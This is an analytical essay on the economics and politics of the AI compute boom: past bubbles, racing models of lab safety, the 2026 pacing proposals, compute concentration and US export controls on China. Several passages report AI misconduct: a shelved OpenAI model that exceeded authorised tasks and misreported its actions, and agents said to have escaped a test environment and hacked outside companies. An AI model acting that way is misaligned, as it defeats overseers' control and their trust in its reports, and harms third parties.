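A successful product, a rush of funding and specialised hardware have come together in AI once before. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, an expert system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Expert systems apply rules that programmers write after questioning human experts, and XCON had thousands of these rules. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

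Other companies wanted the same, and by 1985 corporations were spending about $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on their own expert systems. Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers designed for logical reasoning. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, partly because they feared falling behind.

Many American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers with circuits built for it. These machines could, for example, check the type of data while doing the arithmetic. But they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and ordinary processors were improving fast because a far larger market paid for their development. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could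 run Lisp well for less money. The market for specialized Lisp computers, worth about half a billion dollars, largely collapsed within a year.

Expert systems disappointed their owners too, because they failed on cases their rules didn't cover and companies had to rewrite the rules whenever their products changed. The US defence research agency cut its AI funding in the same period, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without a commercial success. The downturn became known as an AI winter.

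The comparison with today fails because the two technologies had different limits. An expert system contained only the knowledge people had typed into it, so a faster machine gave the same answers sooner. Today's models get better when developers train them with more compute, so buyers, unlike Lisp users, have that reason to want the next chip. There is also no ordinary processor that can take over the work of AI chips. The nearest equivalent of the Sun workstation would be a small model that runs on a laptop or phone and is good enough for most jobs. If people stopped needing the largest models, the data centres built for them would lose much of their value.

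### Railways and fibre

During Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, investment in railway building peaked at around 7% of national income. Railway shares lost more than half their value by 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. The lines they did build carried passengers and freight for decades. The four big spenders' 2026 budgets are smaller relative to the economy, at about 2.3% of US output, but about two-thirds of Google's technical spending goes on equipment that lasts only six years.

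The telecom boom of the late 1990s is closer to the AI boom in how companies paid for it. American telecom firms borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for an expected surge in internet traffic. Equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products, and one maker, Lucent, promised about $8 billion of such loans. When customers such as the telecom company Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales, much as Nvidia would in the example above.

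The fibre glut was worse than the AI industry's position today for two reasons. Only a few per cent of the fibre was in use in 2002, while AI data centres are full. Engineers had also found ways to send many signals through one fibre at once, so each cable already laid could carry far more than its owners had planned. A similarly large gain in AI efficiency might leave chips idle, but when DeepSeek made AI cheaper in 2025, usage rose and spending continued.

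The fibre's owners lost their money, but later internet companies got cheap capacity because glass lasts for decades and engineers could upgrade the equipment at each end. AI chips won't leave a similar legacy. The buildings, power lines and grid connections are more like the fibre, because a later owner could use them to run new chips.

### What would a bust do to AI capability?

A bust would slow the growth of the world's compute but probably wouldn't shrink the total for several years. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5× a year. The latest year's sales then make up 60% of all the compute in use, and the last two years' sales 84%, so most of the chips would be nearly new when the bust came. If spending on chips then fell by half and price-performance kept improving 1.49× a year, the world's compute would still grow by about 45% in the first year, before subtracting retired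 chips.

Chips would also stay in frontier use past the four-year limit. Old chips leave the frontier mainly because developers can buy better ones, so they would remain competitive for longer if labs couldn't afford new chips or designers released them less often.

Most of the chips would keep running after a bust, whoever owned them. An AI chip draws about 1 kilowatt, or perhaps 2 with its share of the servers and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 2 kilowatts for a year costs $1,400, about 4% of what a Blackwell chip costs in one of Nvidia's large systems. A lender that seized a data centre would do better to rent the chips out cheaply than to switch them off. Universities and small companies could then afford experiments that only large labs can pay for now.

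Trained models would survive too. Anyone who has downloaded an open model such as DeepSeek's R1 can keep using it even if the company that made it fails. A bankrupt lab would probably sell its private models, since they would be among its most valuable assets. Published methods would remain available to everyone, and research can continue with little money. Neural-network researchers made important advances during the AI winter, including the LSTM in 1997.

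Frontier development would suffer most, because it depends on large sums from a few companies. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would have to cut costs by about half from their third-quarter level to live on its revenue. It would need to keep serving customers to earn that revenue, so most of the cuts would fall on research and new models. Anthropic is close enough to breaking even that it could keep more of its research going, and Google could still pay for much of its AI work with revenue from search. Some frontier work would continue, with fewer labs and smaller increases in compute. On the estimates given earlier, progress would fall to between 25% and 60% of its present rate if spending stopped growing, and further if spending dropped.

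Those estimates assume that chips keep getting better, and a long bust would slow that improvement too. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are expanding to meet the demand they expect in 2028 and later. If they cancelled new factories in 2027, the world would have fewer chips around the end of the decade, even if demand for AI had recovered by then. The fibre that Lucent's customers left behind was still usable when internet traffic caught up, but cancelled factories would leave no chips to use later.

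## Does the race leave less room for safety?

While the boom lasts, a lab that spends an extra month making a model safe may fall a month behind a rival. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Labs do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it shelved a new model in September 2026. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of the race that help explain when a lab will be careful and when it will hurry.

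### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so

**score = c − s**

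and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each one chooses

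**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, every team chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. No team can do better by changing its choice alone. Cutting s by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.002 because a win leads to success only 40% of the time. The cut would also make its AI one percentage point more dangerous in the one case in five where it wins, which costs the same 0.002.

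Yet all five teams would be better off if they all took more care. If every team chose a care level of 0.8, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, the risk of disaster would fall to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.08 to 0.16. A team that moved to 0.8 alone would cut its own chance of winning from 20% to under 7% and its payoff to 0.05, while the overall risk would fall only to 57%. As in the spending race, a team that holds back alone loses out, so labs have an honest reason to ask for rules that bind all of them.

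The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

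Extra teams usually add risk, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to make its AI safe. Enmity between teams also adds risk, because it makes winning worth more to them.

The researchers were surprised by how teams' knowledge of capabilities affects safety. A team that learns it is weak drops its precautions to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

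More teams can also lower the risk in one case, where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Cloud companies' investments have probably kept more labs at the frontier, which raises n in this model. Funding that helps a follower catch up shrinks the leader's lead. But if chips and money decide who wins, and skipping precautions gains little, then μ is high and the risk is low. The model therefore doesn't imply that more funding is always dangerous. The narrow leads look like the most worrying feature of the race in late 2026, since even a short delay could cost a lab its place.

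### Could rivals slow down without an agreement?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams choose once and there is one winner, but real labs release a series of models and can change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. If the more capable firm goes above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk grows with the distance above the threshold.

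In this model, two evenly matched firms both pause if they are only a little above the threshold and both race if they are far above it. A plausible reason is that a short pause removes the danger in the first case but hardly changes it in the second. If safety research gains one unit a month, a firm two units above the threshold has to pause its growth for two months, while a firm 24 units above has to pause for two years. Self-interest can therefore lead evenly matched firms to hold back, which the 2013 model rules out, but only if they act early.

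The later model also changes the conclusion about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that low risk keeps the firms racing forever, high risk rules that out, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. A firm is unlikely to hold back if it can't see whether its rival is doing the same. In the 2013 model, teams don't watch for broken promises, so they use knowledge only to judge how much care they can drop. The newer assumption seems closer to the present, because labs already know a good deal about one another's models and now want to know whether rivals would keep a promise.

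Countries may also have selfish reasons to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets safety at 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If we treat those numbers as chances of avoiding disaster, a country that races has an expected payoff of at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. If two equal countries both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2, where W is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. Pausing is then better for both whenever W is below 0.3. The argument fails if losing would itself be a catastrophe, as many American officials believe a Chinese lead would be.

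People may not weigh the risk this carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the game. Players' positions in the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their personal attitude to risk did. This fits the 2013 model, in which weak teams take the biggest chances, but it gives less reason to hope that labs will slow down once the danger is great enough. However, the players risked only their own winnings, and they didn't have the lawyers, safety staff and months to think that a company has.

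### What the labs have done

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public.

Anthropic's account fits the racing model well. Holding back its AI model offered protection only until someone else released something similar, which OpenAI did within months. But the account is the company's own, and the unreleased model may also have needed more work before it was ready to sell.

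The best-known evidence of hurried testing concerns OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine its o3 model, whereas OpenAI had spent six months evaluating GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is probably true of routine checks, but automation doesn't help much with dangers that nobody yet knows to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

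Labs have also written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready, *Time* reported.

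The worked example provides an argument for such clauses, since the lone careful team gave up most of its chance of winning and lowered the overall risk by only three percentage points. But if every lab has the same clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. The lab judging whether its rival's model is dangerous enough to justify the change would also be under commercial pressure.

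Figures on how much labs spend on safety are scarce. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. OpenAI broke up the team the following May, and *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received that much compute. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number.

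A lab that spends a smaller share of its budget on safety could still do more safety research. If its budget triples from $100 million to $300 million while safety's share falls from 10% to 5%, safety spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Spending on everything else rises from $90 million to $285 million. Whether that leaves the lab safer depends on how much harder its models become to control as they improve, which nobody can measure yet.

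### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two tests on which the model did worse than the previous one. One measured whether it stayed within the tasks people had authorised, and the other whether it correctly reported what it had done.

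OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be much better at working without help, when Anthropic was already ahead of it with business customers. This is the strongest recent evidence that competition doesn't always override safety.

However, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a year earlier. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two smaller models the week before, so it already had something new to sell. OpenAI's agents had also recently caused a public scandal. In July, OpenAI disclosed that they had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

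The two failed tests also measured things that customers care about. A business won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so in such cases competition rewards safety. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), includes this incentive because a developer who skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Customers offer much less protection against dangers they never see, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of control inside the lab. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop a lab from using the model for its own research.

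In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that labs can compete to be safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. In the racing model, this competition would reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If better recruits and more reliable products restored half the speed a team loses through precautions, the five teams in the worked example would choose a care level of 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in believing that leading the race is good for safety. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

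### The proposals of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project) reports that they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

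The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed that aim and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Amodei made a more specific case in September. He said that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show what might go wrong, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On November 30 he outlined a law to provide that time, and on the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal that acts on a different part of the race.

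| Proposal | What it changes in the race |
|---|---|
| Tools for verifying a slowdown (July letter) | Lets each lab or country see whether others are holding back |
| Outside evaluators working inside labs (Amodei) | Same, and makes it harder to hide weak precautions |
| Required risk assessments, tests and audits (Amodei) | Sets a minimum for s |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next (Amodei) | Lowers the top speed |
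| Government power to block training or release (Amodei) | Enforces the minimum for s |
| Labs prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold (Altman and Brockman) | Makes labs pause near the safety threshold, where pausing helps most |
| Cooperation with China (Amodei) | Lowers e, and brings in teams that US law can't reach |

Setting a minimum for s is the most direct remedy, because it removes the reward for being less careful than everyone else. However, regulators would need a way to measure s, and current tests find only the problems that someone has thought to look for. The evaluators would reduce the risk in the 2026 model but might raise it in the 2013 model if a lab's rivals learned of its progress through them. They could avoid most of that danger by reporting on precautions and keeping their findings about capabilities confidential.

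### How much time would the wait buy?

The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. METR, which has assessed Anthropic's safety practices since October, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

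*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" when US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By the central estimate given earlier, doubling a lab's compute gains it about three months, so a six-week delay cancels roughly half of that advantage. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This shows that extra time can produce real safety work, and also how much security work the company had left undone.

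The wait would gain less time than Amodei hopes for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because a lab can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of almost six months after every new model.

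Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter if research continued during them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason for doubt, because in one version of its model racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed. A speed limit would then also need some way to keep labs from going as fast as it allows.

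### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are using regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

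He is right about fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small lab's budget. If tests and audits cost $50 million, that would be 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but more than a third of what a lab like MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. A law could avoid most of the problem by covering only the most capable models, but it would then miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates also consider dangerous.

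The charge is less convincing for the waiting period. A wait that applies to models at the frontier slows the leader most and gives followers time to catch up. Anthropic would benefit mainly if the wait also applied to followers as they approached the frontier, or if it replaced a stricter rule.

Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks why its chief executive should set the pace. His objection is to who writes the rules, so the rules themselves could still be good. Jasper Jackson similarly argued in Transformer that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra looked right, but that the decision shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make.

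Sacks would rather the labs slowed down voluntarily. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told them they are the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He rejected their request for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel, and argued that product liability and the market already discipline them.

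Liability makes carelessness more expensive, in the same way as the personal risk in the 2019 model, but it only works for harm that a company can afford to pay for. The disasters in the racing models would cost more than a lab is worth. The labs also can't safely agree to slow down if competition law might treat the agreement as a conspiracy, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but by December Congress had passed no law to enforce it.

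### Should safety researchers leave?

Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to found modern AI, doesn't expect regulation to come in time. In October he asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He argued that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each lab's claim that it must develop the technology first because only it would use it responsibly. He would like people to join projects such as his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has won more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

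In the racing model, staff departures could slow the labs by making them less capable, or they could reduce safety (s) by removing the people who argue for precautions. The second effect is a serious risk. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on staff who could run the tests and persuade managers to act on the results. Bengio acknowledges that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders do.

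His case is stronger for staff whose warnings no longer change anything. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and described colleagues as resigned to the race, each trying to make their own work as safe as possible. If such people leave, a lab loses little caution and may find it harder to recruit. Some can also keep influencing the labs from outside. Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which now assesses Anthropic's models, and where neither his pay nor his colleagues' depends on the next release.

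## Which companies and countries gain power?

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can't take its chips with them, and a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five big cloud companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If the world's total grew 2.5× a year over that period, as chip sales did, the five companies acquired about 73% of the added compute. Their share would level off near 73% unless they started buying a larger part of each year's chips.

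Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at over 1 million, nearly all of it rented. The labs choose what to build, but they depend on capacity from cloud companies, which decide who gets it.

### What keeps new companies out

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the cost structure of large AI models favours a few big developers. A model costs a great deal to develop and far less to offer to one more customer, so

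**average cost per customer = development cost ÷ number of customers + cost of serving one customer**

Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on development and $100 a year serving each customer. A lab with 100 million customers spends an average of $200 per customer, and one with 10 million spends $1,100. If both charge $250 a year, the larger lab makes a profit of $5 billion, which it can spend on its next model, and the smaller one loses $8.5 billion. Having more customers is less of an advantage here than in ordinary software, where serving another customer costs almost nothing.

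Designing a custom chip adds another fixed cost. In the earlier example, paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's saved $9,600 a chip. If the design costs $1 billion, a company must buy about 104,000 chips to recover the money. A company that needs only 20,000 would pay $50,000 a chip for the design alone.

A custom chip can also tie a lab to its supplier. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at its Indiana campus. Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's computing fleet at the time, measured by power. Anthropic can't move those chips to another cloud company, and it would have to rewrite much of its low-level software to replace them. It limits this dependence by also using Google's and Nvidia's chips, but a new lab might not have enough engineers to support three kinds of chip.

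Few of the big supply deals are still formally exclusive, but in a shortage a long contract has much the same effect, because capacity that a cloud company has promised to one lab can't go to another. Universities are in a worse position than start-ups. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists, and wants Congress to give them much more money for compute.

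Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that operate at several levels of the industry. Google designs chips, rents them out and sells its own models, so it could favour its own lab when capacity is short. Anthropic described this risk to its investors.

### Why the lead keeps changing hands

These barriers haven't let one or two labs pull away from the rest. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each overtaken one another in the past two years. Several companies have also held the record for the largest data centre. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held it in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 1 took it a month later. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held it since, according to Epoch AI.

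Falling prices also limit what a leading lab can charge, because it can keep the price of an ability high only until others match it. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of ability has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, work that cost $1,000 would cost about $110 a year later.

This is good evidence that no lab has a secure monopoly on capable models, but much weaker evidence that the cloud companies' position is insecure. Someone who downloads an open model still needs chips to run it and may well rent them from Amazon or Microsoft. Companies that rent chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI get paid whichever lab is ahead. Ownership of compute has become more concentrated while the lead in models has kept changing.

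### The United States and China

Ownership by country is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates, based largely on customs records, show where chips are, not who uses them. Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia, so their developers have more compute than China's share suggests.

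*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the AI industry. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models, despite a sevenfold difference in compute. It rates the G7 group as dominant in chips, cloud computing and applications, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. China also leads in energy.

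The two findings are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of a lab's compute, and a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover. The rest of the compute determines how many experiments a country's labs can run and how many people and businesses they can serve. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) therefore argues that American officials pay too much attention to test scores and too little to total compute. Revenue supports this argument, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's count.

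### Export controls since 2022

The United States has tried to keep its lead in compute by restricting what companies can sell to China. It first restricted sales to particular firms, including Huawei in 2019, and sales of chipmaking machines. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips in general.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
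| October 2023 | The rules cover more chips, including some that Nvidia had redesigned to comply |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20, a chip it made for China |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | The US approves exports of the faster H200 |
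| May 2026 | The US confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
| November 2026 | The US extends controls to Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |

MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, notes that the H200 was the most capable American AI chip approved for China up to then. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* reports that the US Treasury takes 25% of the revenue from such sales to China. However, Stan reported in September that the licensed chips still weren't shipping (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

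The confirmation in May covered any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though officials disagreed about whether the loophole ever existed.

Until November, a Chinese company could often legally use restricted chips by renting them in another country. The newest rule requires data centres abroad that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing. The government issued the rule on November 16. It took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.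 Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

How strictly the government applies these rules depends partly on diplomacy. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a rupture with China. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, and the deadline for extending the wider trade truce is January 10.

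### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. This implies that China has about 9% of the world's AI compute, close to the 10% in the customs-based estimate.

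Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. In one, it added up the chips that were reported in indictments and the news to have gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

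The second method starts inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by how much each one sells, and adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000. The two methods agree, which is mildly reassuring, although some of the same cases appear in both. The main uncertainty is the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

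Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Direct purchases by universities appear much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year.

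### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

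Memory limits Huawei most at present. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for its 2026 chips comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

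Only 16% of the chips have Chinese HBM, and about a third depend on foreign HBM that US rules now forbid companies to sell to China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as the domestic supply, Huawei's output would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's.

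Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest American data centre was about Horinger's size two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's Indiana site.

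### Do the controls preserve a lead or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to how much American chips would add to China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so the sale would equal three million H100s, more than three times what Huawei will make this year. Epoch AI estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the sale would multiply its total by 2.5. While chips are scarce, sales to China also leave fewer for American buyers.

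China's developers still want Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, counts 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

Critics reply that the controls give Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Nvidia's software improved partly because the best labs used it, found its weaknesses and reported them. If Chinese labs have to use Ascend chips, Huawei gets that help instead. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. Huawei's production figures don't support a Huawei executive's stronger claim, reported in Geopolitechs'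 *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American curbs.

The critics' best evidence is what happened when the United States relaxed its rules. It allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, and China restricted imports. It approved the H200 in December, but nine months later the chips weren't reaching Chinese buyers. China seems willing to give up some compute now to build its own industry, so lifting the controls might not win the market back. But China was developing its own chips for years before the current boom, so the controls can't be the only reason for that effort.

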